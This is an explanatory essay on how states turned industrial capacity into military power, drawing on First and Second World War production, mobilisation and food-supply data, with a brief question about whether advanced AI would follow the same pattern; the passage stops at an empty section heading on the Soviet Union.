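# How industrial capacity has been turned into military power, and whether advanced AI would follow the pattern

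## What does it mean to turn industrial capacity into military power?

Military power is the ability of a country's existing armed forces to defeat or deter particular opponents. Industrial capacity is what a country's plants, machines, workers, energy and materials could produce in a year. Countries with strong forces have usually had large industries, because a modern army uses up vehicles, fuel and ammunition faster than a small economy can supply them. But large economies have sometimes been more weakly armed than smaller ones.

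In 1939 the United States produced more than twice as much as Germany, but the American government spent about 1 per cent of national output on the armed forces and the German government 23 per cent. These estimates, from Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998), imply that Germany spent roughly ten times as much on its forces as the United States did. Ukraine likewise outspent Japan in 2025. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), estimates that Ukraine spent $84.1 billion on its military, or 40 per cent of its national output, while Japan spent $62.2 billion, or 1.4 per cent, which implies that Japan's economy was about twenty times the size of Ukraine's. If anything, the comparison understates Ukraine's effort, because SIPRI converts at market exchange rates, at which a dollar generally buys more in Ukraine than in Japan, and counts financial military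 aid as the donor's spending.

A large economy gives a state military potential, the resources that it could devote to war, whether or not it does. Mobilisation means shifting people, factories and machinery, materials, and money from civilian to military use.

### The chain from output to battle

It takes three steps to turn economic output into victory in battle. First, a state takes a share of national output for war. It then turns that share into munitions (weapons, ammunition and military vehicles, ships and aircraft) and trained forces. Finally, its commanders use both against an enemy. The research organisation RAND similarly divides national military capability into strategic resources (such as budgets, manpower and the defence industry), "conversion capability" (which includes strategy, doctrine and training) and combat proficiency.

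Efforts to turn industry into military power can fail before any factory changes what it makes. Voters may see no threat, or a government may lack the officials to tax, ration and direct an economy at war. Knorr (1956), in *War Potential of Nations*, therefore counted the will to fight and the administrative skill of government, along with economic capacity, as elements of latent military strength. *The War Ledger*, a study of major wars, likewise bases its predictions of winners on a political system's ability to mobilise resources as well as on the resources themselves.

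Even money that reaches the war effort can yield few weapons. In June 1917 the German interior minister, Karl Helfferich, complained that finished and half-finished factories stood idle for lack of coal and workers. In March 1942 American army officers warned that the country would soon have guns without sights, tanks without guns, and ships waiting for steel plate. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, quotes both complaints and attributes them to the same problem, in which a government orders more industrial plant than the economy can supply. The waste was part of a downward spiral in Germany, while the United States could absorb it. Higher prices also reduce the number of weapons a given budget can buy. Russia's arms industry has found new routes for components that Western sanctions cut off, but SIPRI reports that this has raised procurement costs.

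Poor leadership, bad strategy, low morale and distance can all reduce the military power a country gets from its industrial capacity. Morale failed in the Russian army in 1917, the French in 1940 and the Italian in 1941. But Harrison argues that such collapses were rare in the two world wars, that defeat more often stiffened an army than broke it, and that these human factors tended to even out between the sides, so material superiority decided the result. He concedes that British and American troops often lost when they met Axis forces with equal numbers of men and guns. His argument is also about long wars between coalitions, in which the human factors had time to even out.

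A country can be defeated before it has time to turn its industrial capacity into military power. Germany defeated France in 1940 before the Allies had turned most of their potential into weapons. *Military Power Potential*, an encyclopedia article, says that potential adds to a country's operational strength only to the extent that the country gets the opportunity to mobilise. According to Harrison, economic weight began to affect the outcome at the Battle of the Marne in 1914 and the Battle of Moscow in 1941, when the attackers' plans for a quick victory failed.

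### Measuring the economy and its military effort

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. It is broader than industrial capacity because it includes farming and services as well as manufacturing. But a state at war can redirect much more than its factories, so historians use GDP as a rough ceiling on what a country could supply to its forces. To compare countries, they must value very different products in one set of prices, and Harrison presents his own figures as only indicative.

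GDP per head, used here as the measure of development, affects how much of that ceiling a state can reach. In 1938 Britain and its colonies (excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada) had almost the same GDP, about $284 billion each at 1990 prices. But Britain had 47.5 million people and the colonies had 454 million, so GDP per head was $5,983 in Britain and $627 in the colonies. Harrison observes that in the First World War, when the balance was similar, colonial income was far less available for fighting Germany. It was a long way from the front, colonial administrations could not easily tax it, and most of it already went on keeping the population alive. A country of low-productivity farmers cannot send many of them to the army or the arms plants, because those who remain could not feed everyone.

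Across fourteen cases from the two world wars, Harrison finds that level of development, together with allowances for ocean distance and the Soviet command economy, accounts for more than four fifths of the variation in how fast states shifted resources to war in their first full year of fighting. The direction of the effect of development is more certain than its size, because the sample is small and the Soviet allowance sets aside the case that least fits the pattern, a poor country that mobilised faster than any other.

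The military burden is military spending as a share of national output. SIPRI puts the world's burden at 2.5 per cent in 2025. The spending covers soldiers' pay, operations and construction as well as weapons, so two countries with the same burden may be buying very different things.

Munitions output can be measured by counting weapons or by adding up their value. Counts are concrete but crude, because a 10-ton Soviet T-70 and a 55-ton German Tiger each count as one tank. Even so, the Allied lead over the Axis in 1942–44 was so large that no plausible correction for weight would eliminate it. Using values makes it possible to add unlike weapons together, but the price of a weapon changes.

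### Current and constant prices

Suppose an economy makes 10 guns at 10 roubles each and 900 loaves of bread at 1 rouble each. Guns account for 100 of its 1,000 roubles of output, a burden of 10 per cent. A few years later, at war, it makes 60 guns and 400 loaves. Mass production has cut the price of a gun to 5 roubles, and scarcity has raised the price of a loaf to 2 roubles. At current prices (those of the later year), guns account for 300 roubles out of 1,100, or 27 per cent. At constant prices (those of the first year), they account for 600 out of 1,000, or 60 per cent.

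Both figures are arithmetically correct. Constant prices track volumes, so they show how far the mix of output has shifted between weapons and civilian goods since the base year. Current prices show what the state is giving up now, given what those goods now cost. When weapons become cheaper relative to everything else, the burden at current prices falls below the burden at constant prices, even though factories are producing more weapons than ever.

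The measured defence burden of the wartime Soviet Union depends heavily on which year's prices are used. Harrison (1989), in *Soviet National Income and the Burden of Defence, 1937 and 1940-1944*, calculated that at 1937 prices defence took 101 per cent of national income in 1943 and more than 90 per cent in 1944. At 1944 prices, the 1944 figure was below 30 per cent. Between 1940 and 1944 the average price of consumer goods had risen nearly twelve times relative to the price of munitions. Some of this change came from more efficient production, since he estimated that the labour needed to make a given quantity of munitions had fallen to little more than half, but most of it came from inflation. The government ran deficits while holding down official prices, and people spent the surplus money in the peasant markets, where by 1943 food cost 12 to 13 times what it had in 1940.

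Harrison rejected both results. A burden of 101 per cent would leave a country to live on foreign aid and worn-out capital, and Soviet civilians were badly off but consumed more than that. He therefore re-estimated the cost of consumer goods from the labour needed to make them, which gave a burden of roughly three quarters for 1942–44. He acknowledged that he had built this third measure to fall between the two he had rejected. The paper was preliminary, and his 1998 chapter gives a burden of 61 per cent for both 1942 and 1943, valued at the labour and capital costs of 1937.

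The choice of prices matters less for other countries. In 1944 the American burden was 42 per cent at current prices and 45 per cent at constant ones, and the two German series never differ by more than a percentage point. The choice matters most where weapons get cheaper quickly, or where a government suppresses inflation in one part of the economy and prices rise in another instead.

### Output, share and efficiency

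A simple identity ties the first two links of the chain together:

**M = Y × s × e**

A country's military output over a year can be written as M = Y × s × e, where Y is national output, s is the share mobilised, and e is the military output from each unit of mobilised resources. The equation is true by definition, because e is calculated from the other three quantities. It doesn't cover what happens in battle, and by itself it explains nothing, but it does show that a shortfall in one factor can be offset only by a proportionate gain in another.

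Harrison gives an illustration from the eastern front, where the German and Soviet economies were of similar size. If the Germans mobilised 60 per cent and the Soviets only 30, he reasons, the Germans would win. Give each side an output of 400 and the same efficiency, and the first puts 240 into the war and the second 120. To draw level the second side would have to double its share, its economy or its efficiency. (Victory follows only if the two armies also fight about equally well.)

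The table multiplies output by share for some cases. GDP is in billions of dollars at 1990 prices. The products are rough because the shares were calculated using other price bases.

| Country and year | GDP | Share going to war | GDP × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1940 | 943 | 2% | 19 |
| Japan, 1940 | 192 | 22% | 42 |
| Germany, 1942 | 417 | 63% | 263 |
| Soviet Union, 1942 | 274 | 61% | 167 |
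| United States, 1944 | 1,499 | 42% | 630 |
| Japan, 1944 | 189 | 76% | 144 |

*GDP and shares from Harrison; the last column is multiplication.*

In 1940 Japan, already at war in China, put more than twice as much into its forces as the United States did, from an economy about a fifth as large. By 1944 it was devoting three quarters of its output to the war, but its war effort was less than a quarter of the American one. Even devoting all its output would have brought it to less than a third of the American figure. Harrison concludes that the Japanese and Italian rates of mobilisation did not matter, since a high percentage of a small quantity is still small. That is right for 1944, but Japan's rate did matter in 1940, because the United States had not yet mobilised its larger economy.

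The German and Soviet rows show that e can make a large difference to weapons output, but e measures more than factory efficiency. In 1942 Germany devoted over 50% more resources to the war than the Soviet Union, yet the Soviet Union built 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns to Germany's 6,200, and 21,700 combat aircraft to Germany's 11,600. This was partly because the Soviet Union used its factories better and partly because the two countries built different weapons, with Germany also building 244 submarines that year. These counts ignore quality, and neither country's GDP includes supplies from allies or occupied countries.

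The three factors also affect one another. American output nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944, partly because mobilisation used capacity left idle by the Depression, so raising s also raised Y. Soviet output fell by about a quarter between 1941 and 1942 under the German invasion, but the resources going to the war still rose because s more than doubled. Raising s too quickly can also lower e, as in the case of Helfferich's idle factories.

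### Converting plant, building plant and drawing on stocks

A state that wants more weapons can convert civilian factories to make them. This saves time because the buildings, machines and workforce already exist, but the owners may not want to give up their civilian business. In his history of the American economy in the Second World War, Tassava describes executives who resisted conversion in 1940–42 because they feared losing customers to competitors that did not convert.

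Building new plant avoids that quarrel, and the plant can be designed for weapons from the start. But construction takes steel, machine tools and labour away from immediate production, so a state makes fewer weapons this year in order to make more later. The American government built new plant on a very large scale during the Second World War. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* cites an estimate that federal direct investment raised the economy's productive capacity by as much as 50 per cent.

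Stockpiled weapons were produced in earlier years, so this year's Y × s × e does not include them. The stock at the end of a month is the stock at its beginning, plus new production and deliveries from allies, minus losses. An army that starts with 1,000 tanks, loses 200 a month and receives 50 new ones will have none left in under seven months. If its car plants need a year to switch to making tanks, the army will run out before they can help, however large their capacity. If the army started with 3,000 tanks, they would last twenty months at the same rates, and the converted plants would have eight months to add to the supply before it ran out. Stocks therefore matter most at the start of a war, while capacity matters most in a war of attrition, which is won by the side that can replace its losses for longer.

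Advanced AI here means AI that can do most cognitive work, including research and running factories, at least as well as skilled people. Would a lead in it become military power through the same chain, with the same losses and delays, or would it change how much a state can produce, spare for war and use well, and how quickly?

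## How much did factories matter in war from 1860 to 1918?

*Myths of the Great War* (Harrison 2014) dates the era of mass armies from the 1860s, when railways first let states assemble and deploy armies of millions. Over the next half century, steel, chemicals and machine tools gave those armies weapons that used up ammunition faster than government arsenals could make it. How much industry helped a country in a particular war still depended on how long the war lasted and whether factory workers had enough to eat.

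### Three cases before 1914

The Confederacy went to war in 1861 with very little industry. The 1860 census counted about 1.3 million manufacturing workers in the United States, only about 110,000 of them in the eleven states that seceded. Those states also had about 9,000 of the country's 30,000 miles of railway. The Union still needed four years to win, because its armies had to invade and hold a very large territory. The Confederacy made or imported enough ammunition for most of its battles. Its soldiers went hungry more often than they ran out of gunpowder, partly because Southern ironworks could not replace the worn-out rails and locomotives needed to carry food.

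What Prussia's factories could make in a year hardly mattered in its wars against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, because it won the main campaign of each with weapons it already owned and railways it had already built. Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks, although Austria had many more people. Five railway lines carried Prussian troops towards the frontier, while Austria had one line to the main theatre. The Prussian infantry had a breech-loading rifle that could fire about five rounds a minute, several times the rate of the Austrian muzzle-loader. Austria's strength was its artillery. By 1870 Prussia had steel breech-loading guns from the Krupp works that outranged the bronze guns of the French, which helped make up for its inferior rifle. Prussia and its German allies moved about 460,000 men to the French frontier in eighteen days, when France had about 240,000 there.

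Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain by 1913, but Britain stayed ahead in the naval race. In August 1914 Britain had about thirty battleships and battlecruisers of the big-gun type that HMS *Dreadnought* had introduced in 1906, and Germany had fewer than twenty. Britain could concentrate on its fleet, while Germany also had to pay for a large army. Broadberry and Harrison (2008), in *Economics of the World Wars*, argue that the naval race also precipitated the two alliances that fought each other in 1914.

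By one account, no state before 1914 could have put half of its national income into a war, as the main combatants later did. Most economies still depended on subsistence farming, and governments lacked the telegraphs, typewriters and literate clerks needed to count people, tax them and direct them into war work.

### The shell shortages of 1914–15

Older field guns jumped backwards when they fired, so the crew had to aim again for every round. In 1897 the French army adopted a 75-millimetre gun whose barrel recoiled while its carriage stayed still, which let the crew fire twenty rounds a minute. Other armies followed, and by 1914 most had doubled their reserves, to between 1,000 and 1,500 rounds per gun. The armies thought this was enough for about six months of fighting (Strachan 2016, *Shells Crisis of 1915*), but a crew firing at the French gun's full rate would have used it up in 50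 to 75 minutes.

The French army ran short of shells within six weeks of the war's start in 1914, during the Battle of the Marne, and the British and German armies ran short by November. Planners had expected transport to limit consumption, because a battery on the move can fire only what its wagons bring up. Once the armies dug in, supply lines stopped moving and far more shells could reach the guns, while the trenches gave gunners many more targets. Factory output then became the limit on how much they could fire. Armies had stocked shrapnel, which kills men in the open, but now wanted high explosive to destroy earthworks. They also wanted heavier guns, which were much more complicated to make.

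Some planners had foreseen a long war. Harrison quotes Moltke, who led the German general staff in 1914, as writing in 1905–06 of a possible "long and protracted struggle". Kitchener, the British war secretary, thought in August 1914 that the war might last two or three years. But a large stock of shells could become obsolete in peacetime, so the armies kept moderate stocks and counted on industry to convert quickly to war production.

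Converting industry to make shells took until 1916. Before the war, governments had made most of their shells in their own factories. Private firms wanted some assurance that re-equipping would pay, so governments gave them large orders with guaranteed profits. But the firms lacked machine tools, and the army had conscripted many of their skilled men. Orders piled up, and manufacturers lowered their standards to meet them. French firms made shells in two parts, and German firms used cast iron instead of steel. Some of the shells burst in the barrel and killed the crew, and others failed to explode. Germany and Austria-Hungary also lost access to copper and to Chilean nitrates, which they needed for explosives. German chemists could make nitrates from nitrogen in the air, but industry needed time to do this on a large scale.

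Strachan thinks that better tactics could have eased the shell shortage. Generals instead blamed the shortage for their failed attacks and fired longer bombardments, which used up even more shells. But he accepts that they did need more guns and shells to break the enemy's line.

### Britain's Ministry of Munitions

In May 1915 the British government fell, partly because of the shell shortage, and its successor created a Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George. That July, Parliament passed the Munitions of War Act, which let the ministry limit the profits of private arms makers, impose arbitration in place of strikes, and stop munitions workers from leaving for better-paid jobs without a certificate. The ministry also built its own factories. France gave a similar job to Albert Thomas, a socialist politician, inside its war ministry. In Russia, businessmen formed a war industries committee,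 but the government was reluctant to work with it.

British factories made 91 artillery pieces in 1914 and 8,039 in 1918. Harrison finds that average monthly output after the Battle of the Somme began in July 1916 was twice the earlier average for rifles, five times for shells, nine times for machine guns and aircraft, and 33 times for tanks. These multiples are approximate because he had only annual figures and divided 1916 equally between the two periods. The tank figure means little because tanks first went into battle in September 1916. The army's stock of shells in France and Britain also grew, from 7.6 million in July 1916 to 27.8 million in February 1918, even though it was firing far more of them.

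The ministry was not responsible for all of the growth, because some of the early increase came from orders the War Office had placed before the ministry existed. Unlike German firms, British firms could also import materials from the United States.

British deaths on the Western Front rose from about 2,000 a month to about 12,000 after July 1916, mainly because the army there had become much larger. In the British sector, though, British deaths per German death fell from nearly two to one and a half. Harrison concludes that the Allies could have expected to lose a contest of manpower alone, and that they won by adding firepower. The claim about manpower seems too strong given his own totals. Across all fronts, about 3,500 Allied soldiers and 2,500 soldiers of the Central Powers died on an average day, a ratio of 1.4 to one, but the Allies mobilised 1.6 times as many men. They might have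 won narrowly without the extra shells, with terrible losses.

### Germany's Hindenburg Programme

Until August 1916 the German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, ordered guns and shells according to how much propellant the country could make, since shells are useless without it. His successors, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, based their orders on what the army wanted. They had some reason to worry about supply, because in July and August the German armies in the west had fired 587 trainloads of field-gun ammunition and received only 470.

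In a 1916 letter, available in English in German History in Documents and Images' *The Hindenburg Program (1916)*, Hindenburg wrote that machines were becoming more important than men and that Germany's enemies could use the factories of the whole neutral world. He argued that Germany could match them only by devoting all its industrial and agricultural output to the war, and he asked for a law making every man between 16 and 60 liable for war work.

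The new command wanted three times as many guns and machine guns, and twice as many shells and trench mortars. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, gives the deadline as May 1917, when the generals expected the next big Allied offensive. But the command's target for powder, 12,000 tons a month, was only a fifth higher than the 10,000 tons that Falkenhayn's staff had set in July.

German powder output was 6,000 tons in July 1916, 6,400 in February 1917 and 9,200 in May, about three quarters of the 12,000-ton target. It reached the target in April 1918, eleven months late. Harrison takes these figures from Gerald Feldman's 1966 history of the German war economy, and they cover only single months, up to eleven months apart.

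Germany also lacked the metal for the programme. In February 1917 steel production was about 250,000 tons below what the planners had expected. Walther Hoffmann's index of raw iron output (1913 = 100), in German History in Documents and Images' *German Industrial Production (1912–18)*, was 69 in 1916, 68 in 1917 and 61 in 1918. The programme therefore took iron from other uses rather than adding to the supply. By the summer of 1917 the armies in the west had 6,700 field guns, up from 5,300, and 4,300 heavy guns, up from 3,700. These are stocks after losses, so the factories had made more guns than the increase shows, and many were newer and better models. Even so, the armies had far fewer than three times as many guns as before.

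Austria-Hungary also took part in the programme, which aimed to double its output of artillery ammunition from two million rounds a month in 1916 to four million. According to *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years, the 1916 level already fully met the army's needs. The empire still invested more than 454 million kronen in powder works, gun factories and workers' housing between November 1916 and April 1917. Its iron and steel output began to fall in 1917.

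The Hindenburg Programme overloaded the railways. New factories needed coal, iron and wagons that existing factories were already using, which is why plants stood idle, as Helfferich complained in June 1917. EBSCO's *Hindenburg Program Militarizes the German Economy* describes major disruption to coal production and transport, along with strikes. Making more shells also required more trains to carry them, on the same tracks as trains carrying food. In Flanders in the autumn of 1917, one German army needed 52 trains a day for ordinary supplies, and on 9 October it fired a further 27 trainloads of ammunition.

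Workers were even harder to find than wagons. The Auxiliary Service Law of December 1916 made men from 17 to 60 liable for war work, but the German parliament added workers' committees and arbitration and let men change jobs for better pay, so the law did little to keep workers in their jobs. The army sent 125,000 skilled men back to the factories and exempted 800,000 more from conscription between September 1916 and July 1917. It also deported about 61,000 Belgians to Germany, having hoped for 20,000 a week. More than 1,300 of them died in the camps within a few months, and fewer than 14,000 agreed to sign work contracts.

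By 1918 more than two million men who could have served in the army were working in Germany. Harrison argues that the army then had more guns than men to use them, and that new artillery and machine guns were rusting on loading docks. He criticises Germany's arms programme as too large for the economy and too focused on guns and powder at the expense of tanks and aircraft. During the spring offensive of 1918 hungry German troops slowed their own advance to search Allied stores for food and wine. The extra guns did help the German army hold its lines in the west in 1917, although its new defensive tactics probably helped more.

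### What each side had, and what it made

Broadberry and Harrison compare the two alliances at three dates. Each figure in the table is the Allied total divided by the Central Powers' total, so 2.9 means the Allies had 2.9 times as much. The great powers are Britain, France and Russia on the Allied side, and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. In the 1918 figures, the United States replaces Russia.

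| Allied total ÷ Central Powers' total | Nov. 1914 | Nov. 1916 | Nov. 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, whole alliances | 5.2 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Territory, whole alliances | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.5 |
| Output, whole alliances | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Output per head, whole alliances | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Population, great powers | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Territory, great powers | 19.4 | 19.4 | 7.5 |
| Output, great powers | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
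| Output per head, great powers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

*Ratios from Broadberry and Harrison.*

All of these ratios use output and population in 1913, so they change only when a country joins or leaves an alliance. The real swing towards the Allies was larger, because output grew in Britain and the United States during the war, while the German and Austrian economies spent much of it producing 20 to 25 per cent less than before.

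The Allies also made more of most weapons.

| | Allies | Central Powers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers mobilised | 41.0 million | 25.6 million | 1.6 |
| Guns | 59,900 | 82,400 | 0.7 |
| Rifles | 13.3 million | 12.1 million | 1.1 |
| Machine guns | 656,000 | 319,000 | 2.1 |
| Aircraft | 124,500 | 47,300 | 2.6 |
| Tanks | 8,919 | 100 | 89 |

*Totals from Broadberry and Harrison. The weapons are those of the United States, Britain, France and Russia on one side, and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other.*

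Guns were the only class of weapon in which the Central Powers led. The count ignores the guns' size and whether there were crews and shells for them, and by 1918 Germany could not be sure of having enough of either. As Broadberry and Harrison point out, the Allied lead in the table grows with the complexity of the weapon, but the figure for tanks reflects a German decision to build very few as well as a difference in industrial capacity. The Allied totals are also slightly low because they leave out Italian production.

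### How mobilisation starved the cities

Russia, Austria-Hungary, Germany and the Ottoman Empire ran short of food during the First World War, although many observers had expected Britain to go hungry first. Before the war, Britain imported about 60 per cent of its calories and Germany only 20 to 25 per cent, while Russia exported grain. Broadberry and Harrison attribute the shortages to the behaviour of peasant farmers.

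A peasant family grew food mainly for itself and sold the surplus to buy cloth, tools and other manufactured goods. When war came, the army took young men and horses off the farms and needed food for both. At the same time, the country's few factories switched to weapons and uniforms, which left much less for the family to buy. Money now bought almost nothing, so instead of selling its grain, the family ate more of it, fed some to its animals and hid the rest.

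Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain in peacetime, keeps 70 and sells 30. In wartime it has fewer men and horses and harvests 90. Because there is little to buy with the money, it keeps 80 and sells 10. The harvest has fallen by a tenth, but sales have fallen by two thirds. If the army then takes 8 of those 10 sacks, the towns get 2.

Governments fed the army first, since hungry soldiers will not fight, and prices in the towns rose sharply. The Russian, Austrian and German governments responded by rationing food in the towns and, to save money, paying farmers low fixed prices, which made farmers even less willing to sell. One observer, Meyendorff, called this "the Russian peasant's secession from the economic fabric of the nation". Broadberry and Harrison compare the peasants to a neutral country, which has no reason to trade with a government that can no longer pay. Some food moved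 to the black market, where the rich could still buy it. Workers eventually starved in the cities while there was still food in the countryside, and strikes and revolutions followed.

British and American farmers produced more during the First World War because their governments let them have higher prices. British farming had also declined so much before the war that good land lay idle, and its farms were productive enough to expand with few extra workers. British families ate less meat in 1918 than in 1913, but more bread. German families ate less of everything, and their official rations supplied little more than half the calories they needed.

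Harrison includes Germany in this group, despite its steel and chemical industries, because much of its labour force still worked on small, unproductive farms, which the government had protected from foreign competition. A country with some of the best factories in the world could still lack enough food for its factory workers.

Harrison thinks mobilisation did more than the Allied naval blockade to cause hunger in Germany, though many people have blamed the blockade for the hunger and for about 750,000 excess civilian deaths. He argues that the blockade could affect at most the quarter of German calories that came from abroad, while mobilisation made the other three quarters more expensive to produce. Germany had also attacked the countries that accounted for 36 per cent of its trade, and they would have stopped supplying it even without a blockade. When the fighting ended, the blockade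 continued and became tighter, yet prices did not rise and rations did not fall.

The evidence from after the armistice is stronger than the argument from calories, because the blockade continued after mobilisation had stopped. The argument from calories works only if the two causes were separate, but German farms had depended on imported fertiliser, so the blockade caused part of the fall in home production. Harrison also says that nobody can measure how much each cause raised the cost of food.

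### Did the Allies squander their advantage?

The historian Niall Ferguson argued in 1998 that the Allies were so much larger that they should have won the First World War quickly. According to Harrison, Ferguson thought two years should have been enough, and that the Germans were significantly better at mobilising their economy. Ferguson concluded that the Allies' lead was "an advantage squandered" through bad management.

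Broadberry and Harrison see much truth in this, but think Ferguson overestimates the lead by looking only at size. They argue that a country's level of development multiplied the effect of its size. A rich country could put a larger share of its output and its men into the war than a poor one, and could supply each soldier with more weapons. Some of the difference came from farming, and some from better tax offices, banks and railways. In terms of M = Y × s × e, a higher income per head raised s and tended to raise e as well.

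The early Allied lead looks smaller on this view, because most of the 793 million people on the Allied side in 1914 lived in Russia or in poor colonies. The Allied great powers had 1.8 times the output of their opponents that year, but only 0.8 times their income per head. If the share of output a coalition could mobilise was roughly proportional to its income per head, their lead was only about 1.4 to one. The same calculation gives four to one for November 1918, when the United States had taken Russia's place. That figure is certainly too high, because American output had to cross an ocean and the American army arrived with few heavy weapons of its own.

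Harrison adds that the Allies needed time to turn this advantage into weapons, and that in July 1916, almost two years into the war, British production was still at an early stage. He also thinks Ferguson is too kind to the Germans, who ended the war with factories they could not run and soldiers they could not feed.

This is a good answer to the claim that the Allies should have won by 1916, but a weaker one to the charge of mismanagement. Harrison himself says the British were slow to learn from earlier industrial wars and from the first battles on the Western Front. The German lead in guns also suggests that Ferguson was partly right about German mobilisation, at least in weapons production. The Allies probably had a smaller advantage than Ferguson supposed, and wasted some of it.

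### How much can nine countries prove?

Broadberry and Harrison support their argument with graphs that plot each country's pre-war income per head against how well it mobilised. The graph of changes in output between 1913 and 1917 covers nine countries, the graph of government spending covers eight, and the graphs of weapons per soldier in Harrison's earlier paper cover six. Richer countries generally did better on all of these measures.

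With so few countries, chance can easily produce a strong correlation between unrelated quantities, which would usually be close to zero in a large sample. A correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test with nine countries, and about 0.81 with six. Even if nine countries gave a correlation of 0.8, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96. These tests also assume that the countries were independent of each other, but they were invading, blockading and lending money to one another.

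Harrison also leaves Italy off his graph of output. The accepted estimates put the Italian economy's growth during the war at a third or more, which would be extraordinary for a fairly poor country with many peasants. He suspects that the estimates are wrong, and he may well be right, but he admits that his conclusion would be less clear with Italy included.

The more serious problem is that the richest countries on the graph were also far from the fighting. The United States, Australia, New Zealand and Canada all had high incomes, and no enemy army occupied their mines and factories, as the German army did in northern France. Harrison tests for this in an appendix, using twenty cases from both world wars. When he allows for distance, the effect of income on output falls by almost three quarters and is no longer statistically significant. The data therefore can't show whether these economies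 grew because they were rich or because they were safe.

The evidence is better for government spending. In Harrison's fourteen-case comparison, a country with twice the income per head shifted about 19 percentage points more of its output to war in the first full year. The best evidence from the First World War alone is about soldiers, because Harrison has nineteen cases, ten of them front-line states. Allowing for distance again, a doubling of income per head went with an extra 12 or 13 per cent of men aged 15 to 49 in uniform. Nineteen cases are still too few to separate the effect of income from the effects of what usually came with it, such as literate recruits, good railways and a government that could collect taxes.

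## Why did the Allies produce more weapons than the Axis in the Second World War?

Between 1942 and 1944 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union built nearly five tanks for every one that Germany, Italy and Japan built, although the Allies' combined economies were only two to three times as large. Economic size explains much of the Allied lead in weapons, but some of it came from what each side bought with its war budget and how well it kept its factories supplied.

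### Two phases of the war

In 1938 the great powers that would later fight the Axis produced 2.4 times as much as Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan. The ratio fell to 2.0 in 1941 and rose to 3.1 in 1944. Harrison leaves the colonies out of these ratios, counts French output as German after France fell, and moves Italy to the Allied side in 1944.

The 1938 ratio exaggerates the Allies' position at the start of the war, because it includes the United States and the Soviet Union. Britain and France alone had only 0.7 times the output of their three future enemies. With their empires and smaller allies they had 1.4 times as much, but much of that was colonial output, which was hard to use. By 1942 Germany and Japan had conquered territories where nearly 350 million people had lived before the war. If every territory had kept producing what it did in 1938, the two sides (leaving out China) would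 have been almost level, at 1.1 to one. But output fell in the conquered territories and rose sharply in the United States.

Harrison divides the war into two periods. Until the end of 1941 or some time in 1942, depending on the theatre, Germany and Japan used surprise, speed and better fighting skill to beat opponents with larger economies. The war then became one of attrition, and resources decided the outcome. In the west and the Pacific, the Allies had 0.9 soldiers for each Axis soldier in 1941 and 1.9 in 1943.

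He attributes the end of the first period mainly to Axis military failures, which weakens any claim that economics decided the whole war. The Allies could use their resources only because their forces held out long enough.

The table gives military spending as a percentage of national income.

| | US | Britain | USSR | Germany | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1 | 15 | – | 23 | 8 | 22 |
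| 1940 | 2 | 44 | 17 | 40 | 12 | 22 |
| 1941 | 11 | 53 | 28 | 52 | 23 | 27 |
| 1942 | 31 | 52 | 61 | 64 | 22 | 33 |
| 1943 | 42 | 55 | 61 | 70 | 21 | 43 |
| 1944 | 42 | 53 | 53 | – | – | 76 |

*Harrison's figures, at current prices except for the Soviet Union, which he values at 1937 costs.*

Germany mobilised a larger share than any of the Allies in 1942 and 1943, yet the Allies led in every class of weapon.

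| Built in 1942–44, thousands | US | Britain | USSR | Germany | Japan | Italy | Allies ÷ Axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles and carbines | 10,714 | 2,052 | 9,935 | 6,501 | 1,959 | – | 2.7 |
| Submachine guns | 1,685 | 3,682 | 5,501 | 695 | 3 | – | 15.6 |
| Machine guns | 2,291 | 610 | 1,254 | 889 | 341 | 83 | 3.2 |
| Guns | 512 | 317 | 380 | 262 | 126 | 7 | 3.1 |
| Mortars | 62 | 65 | 307 | 66 | 4 | 11 | 5.3 |
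| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 86 | 21 | 78 | 35 | 2 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Combat aircraft | 153 | 62 | 85 | 65 | 41 | 9 | 2.6 |
| Major naval vessels (units) | 6,755 | 651 | 55 | 703 | 438 | 218 | 5.5 |

*Totals from Harrison. The German vessels are all submarines, and roughly half of the American guns were small naval and aircraft weapons.*

### What the war budgets bought

Multiplying GDP by the share mobilised, as in the first section, gives a war effort of about $730 billion for the three main Allies in 1942 and $330 billion for Germany and Japan, a ratio of 2.2. But the Allies made 3.5 times as many munitions by value, so each dollar of their war effort produced about one and a half times as much weaponry as each German or Japanese dollar. The munitions figures come from Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed the economics and planning division of the American War Production Board. Harrison (1988)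 reprints them in *Resource mobilization for World War II*. The comparison is rough, since Goldsmith valued every country's weapons at American prices and the GDP figures use another price base.

The Allies produced more weapons partly because they spent more of their money on equipment. In 1942, the United States spent 3.9 times as much on munitions as on military pay. The ratio was 2.7 in Britain, 2.6 in the Soviet Union and 0.9 in Germany. Measured by value, American factories made six times as many munitions per serviceman that year as German factories did.

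Some of this gap arose because the United States and Britain had large navies and air forces, which need more expensive equipment per person than an army does. The Soviet Union had no such ambitions at sea or in long-range bombing, but it still spent far more on weapons, relative to pay, than Germany did. That ratio exaggerates the difference in how well the two forces were supplied, because Soviet conscripts earned very little and Soviet weapons were expensive to make. In 1942, Soviet factories produced $1,100 worth of munitions per serviceman and German factories produced $900.

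The Allies also relied more on mass production. Their factories made a small range of standard weapons with interchangeable parts, on specialised machines that workers could learn to use quickly. German, Italian and Japanese firms depended more on skilled craftsmen, who could improve a design during production but made fewer weapons. Germany and Japan gained a lot when they moved towards mass production in the middle of the war.

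### How did the Soviet Union avoid collapse?

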